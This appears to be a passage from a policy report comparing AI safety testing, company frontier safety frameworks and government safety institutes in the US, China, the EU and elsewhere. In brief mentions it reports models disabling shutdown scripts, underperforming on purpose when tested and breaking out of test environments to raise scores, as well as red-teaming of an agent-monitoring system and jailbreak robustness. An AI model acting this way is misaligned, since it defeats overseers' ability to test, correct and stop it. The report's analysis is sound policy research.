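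Agents that fail early can look safer than more competent ones, because an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues therefore left out safety criteria for steps that an agent never reached, rather than counting them as passes. In South Korea's runs of its own tasks, this removed 19% of the criteria for model C, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's runs.

Because data on Singapore and South Korea are scarce, the subject of their joint project is useful as some evidence about their agendas. Both governments worked on information leaks during ordinary office work, a problem closer to consumer protection than to loss of control. Baek and colleagues consider this problem neglected because most earlier research on leaks dealt with attackers. However, a single joint project can't establish either country's national agenda, and both countries also belong to a network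 that studies cyberattacks.

### One scale for models from several countries

Concordia AI has tried to compare Chinese and foreign models directly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI measures both the dangerous abilities and the safeguards of each model, so a model looks risky if it has strong dangerous abilities and rarely refuses harmful requests.

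*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, on the third quarter of 2025. The highest risk score of any model to date had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This measure can never fall, and a rise shows that at least one model was riskier than all earlier ones, but not that the average model was riskier.

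Results varied among developers in the same country. Among American models, GPT and Claude had low risk scores throughout, but xAI's Grok had the steepest increase in loss-of-control risk of any model family. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax became riskier and then safer in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk. American developers were at both ends of the scale, which a comparison of national averages would hide.

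In ForesightSafety Bench, a partial check on these rankings, Tong and colleagues also found the Claude models safest overall, with DeepSeek and GPT models level or close behind. On jailbreaks, however, Concordia AI found that only Claude and GPT models consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Including attacks changed the rankings in the Beijing test too. Llama models seemed robust when testers asked for harmful material directly but produced it far more often under jailbreaks, while Claude models did only slightly worse.

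Two tests of the same safeguard can give different results. Concordia AI used two benchmarks to measure how often models refuse harmful questions about biology. On the first, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, compared with only 15% of the models on the second. A government that required a refusal rate above 80% would therefore approve many more models if it used the first benchmark.

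For its platform, Concordia AI relied heavily on tests from the United States, including Meta's CyberSecEval 2 and a test of weapons-related knowledge that the Center for AI Safety helped to create. This is an example of shared methods, with influence running mainly from the United States to China. It means the platform compares countries on risks that American researchers chose to measure. Concordia AI evidently considers those risks important, but the platform can't reveal concerns that appear only in Chinese tests. The loss-of-control score has another weakness because it depends partly on MASK, a test of honesty. Dishonesty may make a model harder to control, but an honest model could still resist correction.

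### Recognising each other's results

If regulators accepted foreign test results, a developer would not have to repeat the same tests in every market. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen proposed only to explore ways of accepting such results. This could mean that a regulator accepts a foreign laboratory's score, grades the laboratory's raw records itself, or accepts a foreign certificate as proof that a product is safe enough to sell.

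The Singapore–South Korea experiment suggests that even the first of these would be difficult. The two institutes trusted each other, wrote the tasks together and used the same grader, yet their scores differed by 23 points in one of six comparisons. With a pass mark of 50%, model B would have passed Singapore's tasks in Singapore and failed them in South Korea. It would be safer to recognize results that both laboratories can reproduce, such as which of several models leaks least, than to recognize an exact score.

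The network has begun to write common rules. In December 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted members in San Diego, where they reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests. NIST (2026), which announced the consensus, noted that it reflected much of the centre's own work and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July 2026, covers the automated evaluation of language models, including how to define a test's objectives and choose suitable tests. These rules would make it easier for members to recognise one another's results than those from China, whose standards bodies are writing their own rules.

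Political content would limit any agreement with China. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and content, so they are unlikely to accept a foreign certificate that does not cover those subjects. European and American regulators would have no use for the political part of a Chinese certificate. Regulators could still recognize each other's results on individual tests, such as whether an agent leaks passwords. This would be harder for tests of whether a model helps with weapons, since a government may not want a rival to see its questions.

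Some obstacles are more practical. A regulator can't recognise a result for an unnamed model, so CAICT would have to publish or privately share each model's name and exact version. Each side would also need to know how the other grades. They could find out with little effort by exchanging a few hundred transcripts of agents doing harmless office tasks, grading them separately and comparing the grades. Neither country would have to reveal a model, a secret test question or a weakness in its defences.

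## Company safety frameworks compared

A safety test is of little use unless the developer has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. Companies publish these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which typically cover risk areas, thresholds, tests, safeguards, conditions for stopping and outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, includes biological and chemical weapons as a risk area. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it can give a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI checks for this ability with automated tests and, where needed, closer study by experts. A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and OpenAI may not release it until these safeguards have sufficiently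 reduced the risk. Independent auditors check the security measures.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai). The commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), require signatories to assess risks before release, set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. Signatories must not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds.

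Four more companies later joined the original 16 signatories, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a framework, including ten of the original 16. The six original signatories not counted were IBM and Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Companies outside China therefore broke their promises too, though no Chinese company was on METR's list.

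Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments by early 2025. Two Future of Life Institute publications differ on whether one of them, Z.ai, has published a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed the framework as published, with implementation in progress, while *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework. The later finding is more reliable because the institute looked for each part of a framework separately and had Z.ai's answers to a survey.

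The 17 Chinese firms that signed safety commitments in December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Zhipu, made less definite promises and did not commit to publishing a framework. According to Concordia AI's summary, they agreed to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent, and advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

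CAICT, whose partner industry alliance had launched the commitments, asked signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, since a Chinese state think tank pointed Chinese companies to American documents.

A revised version came out in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the first five commitments did not change. The sixth now included a duty to assess misuse in "frontier fields", which the text did not define, and no longer mentioned agents and robots. A seventh commitment covered international exchange. CAICT and the alliance also published 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but these were too generic to show what any one company did.

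Sources disagree on whether any company dropped out at that point. AI Frontiers reported that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were absent from the second round. But Concordia AI counted five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) in addition to the original 17, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists DeepSeek as a signatory of the July version. DeepSeek may have missed the launch without withdrawing its signature.

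### Two ways to compare texts

Researchers can compare frameworks using a coded checklist. One researcher writes questions, such as whether a company says when it would stop developing a model, and answers them for each framework. Ideally, a second person answers the same questions without seeing the first answers, and the two compare results. METR's study uses a checklist of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
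|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

All 12 companies plan to update their frameworks, but four give no conditions for halting development. METR also found that the frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only some cover self-replication, persuasion and deception. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company, focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

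A checklist like this records whether an element is present, not how strict it is. A company that only intends to explore outside oversight gets the same credit for accountability as one that has hired a reviewer.

Automatic text similarity is quicker. A simple version counts how often each word occurs in two texts and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

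Here a₁ and b₁ are the number of times word 1 occurs in texts A and B. The result is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

The invented clauses "We will not deploy the model if risks exceed the threshold" and "We might not deploy the model if risks exceed the threshold" differ in one word, so their similarity is 12 ÷ 13, or 0.92, but only the first is a promise. A third clause, "Release is forbidden above that level of danger", creates nearly the same duty as the first but scores 0 against it. Software that compares meanings would do better with the third clause, but might still treat "will" and "might" as close. Translation can also cause errors, because a translator who knows the Western frameworks may borrow their vocabulary. Text similarity is best used to find copied passages, which people can then read.

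A checklist that only recorded whether companies set a risk threshold would count both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, though they differ in what a company must do once a model crosses it. The Seoul signatories must set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". The Chinese signatories must "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", in the Future of Life Institute's translation. Suppose a model crosses the threshold by giving too much help with making a pathogen. A Seoul signatory must follow a procedure it set out beforehand and abandon the model if safeguards cannot bring the risk back down. A Chinese signatory has promised to describe how it identifies and reduces risks, but has made no promise about whether to release the model.

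The meaning of "catastrophic risk" can vary even within one company. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy uses the term for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence.

### The current frameworks side by side

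In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI describes as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. No Chinese company appears to have published its own framework by late 2026. The Future of Life Institute found none at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba in June, and Concordia AI's newsletter had no headline announcing one up to 29 October. The table therefore uses the industry commitments as the nearest equivalent.

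| | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Chinese industry commitments, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons as for Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Biological and chemical risks; cyberattacks; manipulation; uncontrolled AI research; deception; self-replication; collusion | Misuse in undefined "frontier fields" |
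| Thresholds | Capability thresholds, mostly in words | High and Critical | Two kinds of capability level, with earlier alerts | Early-warning indicators and red lines | "Risk baselines", undefined |
| Tests | Risk reports every 3–6 months | Automated tests, then expert study if needed | Early-warning tests of specific threats | Risk analysis and evaluation | Red-teaming and other safety tests |
| Safeguards | Set for each threshold | Set for each threshold | Security level set for each critical capability | Mitigation guidance | General security measures |
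| Stopping | Will consider a pause, depending partly on competitors | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; Critical also restricts development | No external release until remaining risk is acceptable | Red lines, as guidance | No stated condition |
| Outside scrutiny | Roughly yearly review of whether it followed its procedures | Independent security audits | No audit described | Governance guidance | "External oversight", unspecified |

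The Shanghai framework is much closer to the three Western ones than to the Chinese industry commitments. All four frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons and the danger of AI speeding up AI research. The Shanghai framework and Google DeepMind's both have warning levels before the main threshold to give developers time to prepare. The Shanghai framework also covers more forms of loss of control than OpenAI's tracked categories, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

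The frameworks are similar mainly in design, because the Shanghai framework is a guideline for developers in general, while the Western ones are companies' rules for their own models. The laboratory did use its framework as the basis for the risk report that Clark read in 2025, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026. But a developer such as DeepSeek has no duty to act on the results.

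Legislation has recently produced some convergence among Western companies that the table leaves out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that signatories must always consider: the kinds of weapons that Anthropic covers, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, but its compliance framework covers all four risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in 2025, which Zvi criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included risk tiers for harmful manipulation and the EU's other three risks. OpenAI (2026) said it wrote the document to show how its practices match Californian and EU rules.

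American companies have therefore moved towards a common approach, but may not have changed their views of which risks matter most. Their voluntary frameworks are better evidence of those views, and they still differ. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

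### The 45-degree principle

The Shanghai laboratory's work follows the "45-degree law", as its director, Zhou Bowen, calls the principle he presented at the World AI Conference in 2024. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, a developer that improves both at the same rate moves along a line at 45 degrees. A developer below the line has let capability get ahead of safety. Zhou also suggested yellow lines to warn of danger and red lines as limits. In 2025 he added five levels of AI with matching safety standards. Level-four systems outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and should be able to reflect on their own behaviour and adapt it to remain safe.

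The principle has had some official support. Huo Fupeng praised it in 2025 as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. He heads an innovation centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency.

Zhou's 45-degree principle is hard to apply literally because safety and capability have no common unit. If one researcher scores both from 0 to 100 and another scores safety from 0 to 10, the same progress gives a line at 45 degrees on the first graph and a nearly flat one on the second. A developer could also stay on the line and create an unacceptable risk, since a failed safeguard does more damage when the model is more capable. The Western frameworks avoid the problem of units by tying particular safeguards to particular abilities. The Shanghai framework similarly sets separate indicators and red lines for each risk. The Chinese laboratory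 and its Western counterparts thus arrived at much the same design despite starting from different slogans, although Western frameworks already existed when Zhou announced the principle and may have influenced it.

### Ratings by the Future of Life Institute

METR compared what the frameworks contain, while the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, asked experts to judge their quality. Its 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers graded each company in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

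| Company | Country | Safety framework grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

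The four American companies average 1.73 overall and the three Chinese companies 0.74. This gap of about one point is half the gap between Anthropic and xAI. Two Chinese companies without a framework scored higher overall than xAI, which has a framework but, according to the reviewers, no clear procedure for acting when a model crosses a threshold.

Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for frameworks because they have safety teams and signed the industry commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". The index does not show Chinese companies catching up. Since the previous edition, overall grades have fallen for Z.ai and DeepSeek and stayed the same for Alibaba, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the institute also added two indicators and a reviewer, so small changes in grades mean little.

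The grades also depend on what companies disclose. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, and companies get no credit for good internal practices they don't publish. The institute tried to reduce bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. However, it set no fixed weights, and readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed because it kept their individual grades confidential. On one indicator outside the frameworks category, companies get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is as much a policy position as a safety practice.

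An earlier assessment by SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in percentages. Longterm Wiki lists the scores as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI. Both ratings have the same top two companies, place xAI below the other American developers, and found even the best frameworks weak. They are not independent, however, because the Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

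### Why Chinese developers have no frameworks

One explanation is that severe risks are a low priority for Chinese companies. AI Frontiers judged frontier safety in China to be secondary to AI development and economic growth. Developers told visitors in 2026 that existing rules were a burden. CMLKevin and Sun estimated that the main developers have only a handful of staff working on alignment. A company with so few specialists may be unable to write a detailed framework, let alone follow it.

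Another explanation is that Chinese companies expect the state to set the standards. A Chinese standards body has taken on some of the work that Western companies do for themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the national governance framework categorises and grades AI risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the same attitude in the companies and criticised complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" when used as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

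Deference cannot be the whole explanation. The national framework and China's standard for AI risk management are voluntary, so companies that wait for instructions on severe risks still have few binding ones to follow. The government has not discouraged such documents either, since a state-backed laboratory published one and CAICT recommended American examples. Zhipu also explicitly promised in Seoul to publish its own framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing one.

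The low priority of safety doesn't fully explain the missing frameworks either, because some Chinese companies have taken safety measures without writing one. Concordia AI's headlines from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, and ByteDance's new safety department. These steps suggest that the companies are willing to act on particular dangers but see little benefit in publishing general rules that outsiders could hold them to.

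Western companies have had stronger reasons to publish frameworks. The first ones, in 2023, were voluntary, but California now requires large developers to publish one. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If Chinese regulators introduced a similar requirement and companies quickly published detailed rules they already used internally, deference would seem the better explanation for the earlier lack of publication. Thin documents with no thresholds would instead suggest that safety was a low priority. On present evidence, deference probably explains much of the missing documentation, while low priority probably explains the limited effort on safety itself.

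### How texts can converge by weakening

Western companies have changed their frameworks considerably. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

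Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if necessary. Under the third version of its policy, it will only consider a pause, and the decision depends partly on competitors. It can also justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' abilities and safeguards with its rivals'. If that comparison plays a major role, the company's board and a trust that helps oversee it must approve. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards when another developer has released a risky system, as long as it says so publicly, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than the other developer.

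Companies have a serious argument for such clauses. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the world may get the dangerous model anyway, and the careful developer loses influence over how people build and use it. One reviewer objected that under these clauses "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Each company can cite another's lower standard as a reason to lower its own. The lack of Chinese frameworks makes this more likely, because a Western company can't easily show that its Chinese rivals accept the same limits.

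Some parts of the frameworks have become stronger. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company to its framework, and Meta added loss of control. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's 2025 version "clearly better" than its predecessor, partly because it covered misaligned models used internally, but still found it badly underspecified. Anthropic now commissions outside reviews, and METR has examined several of the company's risk reports. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

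Thresholds can also affect what a company tells the public. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The disclosure is evidence that OpenAI was checking its models against the threshold, but it does not show that the company's safeguards were adequate.

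Anyone measuring convergence should record how strong each promise is and who changed it. Suppose a researcher scores stopping clauses on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 is no promise, 1 is a promise only to consider stopping, and 3 is an unconditional promise to stop. If Western companies fall from 3 to 1 while Chinese companies stay at 0, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, even though no Chinese company has changed its promise. METR's checklist might not capture this change. In December 2025, METR credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with conditions for halting development, and a researcher who asked only whether a framework mentions halting could give the weaker versions the same credit.

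## Government programmes, institutes and funding

Companies loosen their safety promises when competitors don't make the same ones. Governments can set common rules and pay for safety research that no company would do for its own benefit. Budgets, institute mandates and official plans are evidence of what each government wants researchers to study. Budgets are better evidence than plans because money spent on one problem can't be spent on another, but governments rarely publish their AI safety spending in enough detail to calculate each topic's share.

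### The institutes and their powers

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that some safety institutes mainly study immediate harms such as bias and loss of privacy, while others concentrate on catastrophic risks. The table covers the eight communities compared here.

| Community | Body | Powers over developers | Main priorities |
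|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in the science ministry | None; tests models by agreement | Cyberattacks, weapons, crime, loss of control |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the standards agency NIST | None; tests models by agreement | Cyberattacks, weapons, foreign models, standards |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network | None evident | Frontier risks, representing China abroad |
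| European Union | AI Office, in the European Commission | Can demand information, test models and impose fines | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | None | Testing, safe model design, checks on content |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a state technology agency | None | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
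| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state research institute | None | Evaluation, policy and technical research |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other partners | None | Bias, deepfakes, privacy, explainability |

The EU AI Office is the only one of the eight that can fine a developer. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute depends on developers' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, a power to stop dangerous development, and independent checks on companies' safety claims.

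In the United States, intelligence, energy and cybersecurity agencies work on AI safety alongside the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* concludes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for testing models or deciding on their release. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but companies take part voluntarily. China has a similar problem, with responsibility divided among the internet regulator, several ministries and the security services.

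Governments' announced funding figures are hard to compare. The British institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, while its American counterpart started with $10 million in 2024. In 2022, Singapore gave the centre that later became its institute S$50 million to cover several years. These figures mix salaries, computing and grants. The Indian government set aside about 205 million rupees for "safe and trusted AI", or 0.2% of its AI programme's budget of roughly 104 billion rupees, though Indian researchers may also get safety funding from other programmes. No equivalent figure for China appears to be public.

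### New names in London and Washington

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to work on criminal misuse of AI.

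In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties include looking for backdoors and hostile influence in foreign models and resisting foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

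Both governments moved away from social harms and kept the work on severe misuse, so the two mandates probably overlap more than before. The change was smaller than the new names suggest. The number of institutes with "safety" in their names fell from two to none, but both kept testing whether models could help with weapons. Five months after its renaming, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, which is a classic safety problem in the English sense of the word.

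### China's association

The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes when they launched it alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. From dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. They saw few signs that it would test models itself.

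They give several reasons for this design. With a network, the government doesn't have to choose among rival institutions, and an association without regulatory powers puts no new burden on Chinese developers. The government also probably supported the association more because it wanted to take part in global discussions than because it was deeply concerned about safety. The people who built the association, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying, were deeply concerned about safety and had watched other countries set up institutes after the Bletchley summit.

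Some of CnAISDA's members already test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The association therefore has real testing capacity through its members, but China's testing would look much the same without it. Singer and colleagues expected it to have an effect by giving its members more influence. AI Frontiers reported that Chinese companies restated their safety commitments under the association's name in July 2025, but those commitments were older than the association.

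Like the first British and American institutes, China's association concentrates on catastrophic risks, while many newer institutes do not. Its stated purpose is therefore closer to that of Britain's institute than India's is. Its work, however, resembles that of Britain's institute less than Singapore's does, because Singapore's institute runs tests.

### China's official texts, 2024 to 2026

Two Chinese bodies, CAICT and TC260, publish most of the official documents on AI safety. TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and works under the guidance of the internet regulator. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes the regulator as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has been slow to add new binding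 rules recently and instead keeps its influence partly through the safety framework that TC260 updates every year. One of the regulator's technical centres helped draft the latest edition, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but it is good evidence of the regulator's concerns.

The table shows how official texts have treated loss of control. The entries for the first two editions and for the agent guidelines come from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

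| Date | Text | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | TC260, first framework | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | TC260, second framework | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control |
| November 2025 | CAICT report | Medium-to-low priority |
| April 2026 | TC260, priorities for new standards | Not among the six topics |
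| May 2026 | Regulator's joint guidelines on agents | "Operational loss of control" listed as a security risk |
| September 2026 | TC260, third framework | Reported cases of models evading control, and concern about self-improvement |

The three frameworks are the best evidence of change, because one committee, TC260, wrote them all and kept the same basic structure. In 2024 TC260 described loss of control as something that might happen one day. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", which recounts industry reports of models disabling shutdown scripts, deliberately doing worse when they noticed a test, or breaking out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface adds that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, which may outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. TC260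 also wants research on shared rules for catastrophic risks, though the framework calls innovation the first priority.

Biological risks have become more prominent too. The second framework warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and proposed keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data, a remedy Western researchers also study. Four days before the third framework came out, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged biological risks from AI alongside loss of control.

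According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's report suggests setting priorities by how severe a harm is, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Harms that are severe, likely and already visible come first. Data leaks from chatbots are a medium priority because they are common but less severe. Loss of control over human-level AI would be extremely severe, but it ranks lower because it is unlikely to happen soon and the technology is immature. The report still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

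How a planner ranks risks depends on how they combine severity and likelihood. Suppose one accident has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people and another has a 1% chance of killing ten million. The expected deaths are 5,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so a planner who multiplied the two factors would put the unlikely accident first. A technology's maturity also affects governance and research differently. A regulator can reasonably wait before writing rules for a technology that doesn't exist, but a research funder may want to start early because solutions take years.

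According to ChinAI, the report's four authors came from CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the public security ministry, and they drew on German research on jailbreaks and Stanford University's AI Index, so ignorance of foreign debates does not explain the ranking. CAICT's interest in frontier risks also predates its 2026 benchmark. The first version, in April 2024, had categories for seeking power and hostility to humanity, but these later disappeared from the published results, so CAICT was partly returning to a subject it had dropped.

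TC260's standards have moved less than its frameworks. China's first national standards on AI security, completed in 2025, dealt with current harms, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted. For 2026, TC260 listed these priorities, according to AI Safety in China:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate people, such as AI companions
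- the safety of agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

TC260 does not name loss of control or weapons, though work on agents and guardrails could help to prevent loss of control. According to Concordia AI, a 90-page TC260 report on agents deals mostly with near-term failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. An appendix on managing risks from agents takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text of the third framework, more than any other topic.

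Official Chinese concern about loss of control has grown since 2024, but mostly in non-binding documents. If TC260's new AI safety working group, which Zhou Bowen chairs, issued a standard on testing for deception or self-replication, that would be much stronger evidence of this concern than another framework.

At least some of the change is a common response to new models. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, AFP reported that the hacking ability of the best models had changed how Beijing saw AI's dangers. TC260 in September 2026 and the British parliamentary committee in November both pointed to agents that had broken out of test environments, which each could have noticed without reading the other's work.

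### Research plans and funding calls elsewhere

The British institute's research agenda of May 2025 covers cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, crime, AI's influence on people, and autonomous systems that might escape oversight. It also covers solutions, namely safeguards, control and alignment. The Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power, and is open to researchers abroad. The project is unusually clear evidence that a state is paying for work on loss of control.

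America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. It also calls for testing frontier models for national security risks. The plan justifies the research partly by military need, since officers can't rely on unpredictable systems. A Chinese or British funder could support the same experiments for different reasons. The plan sets no budget for the programme, so it is weaker evidence than the British fund.

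In 2025 the European Commission opened a tender of about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, with separate lots for weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents. The first four match the risks that companies must always consider under the EU's code of practice, so the research plan follows from the law.

Loss of control appears by name or in substance in all three Western plans but not in TC260's six priorities. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because a standards committee writes down practices that are ready for use, whereas a research fund pays for work on unsolved problems. The right comparison would be with grants from China's science ministry and natural science foundation, or with the budget of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does study loss of control. If Chinese funders published their grants by topic,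 researchers could calculate the distance between state agendas directly.

### A systematic comparison of documents

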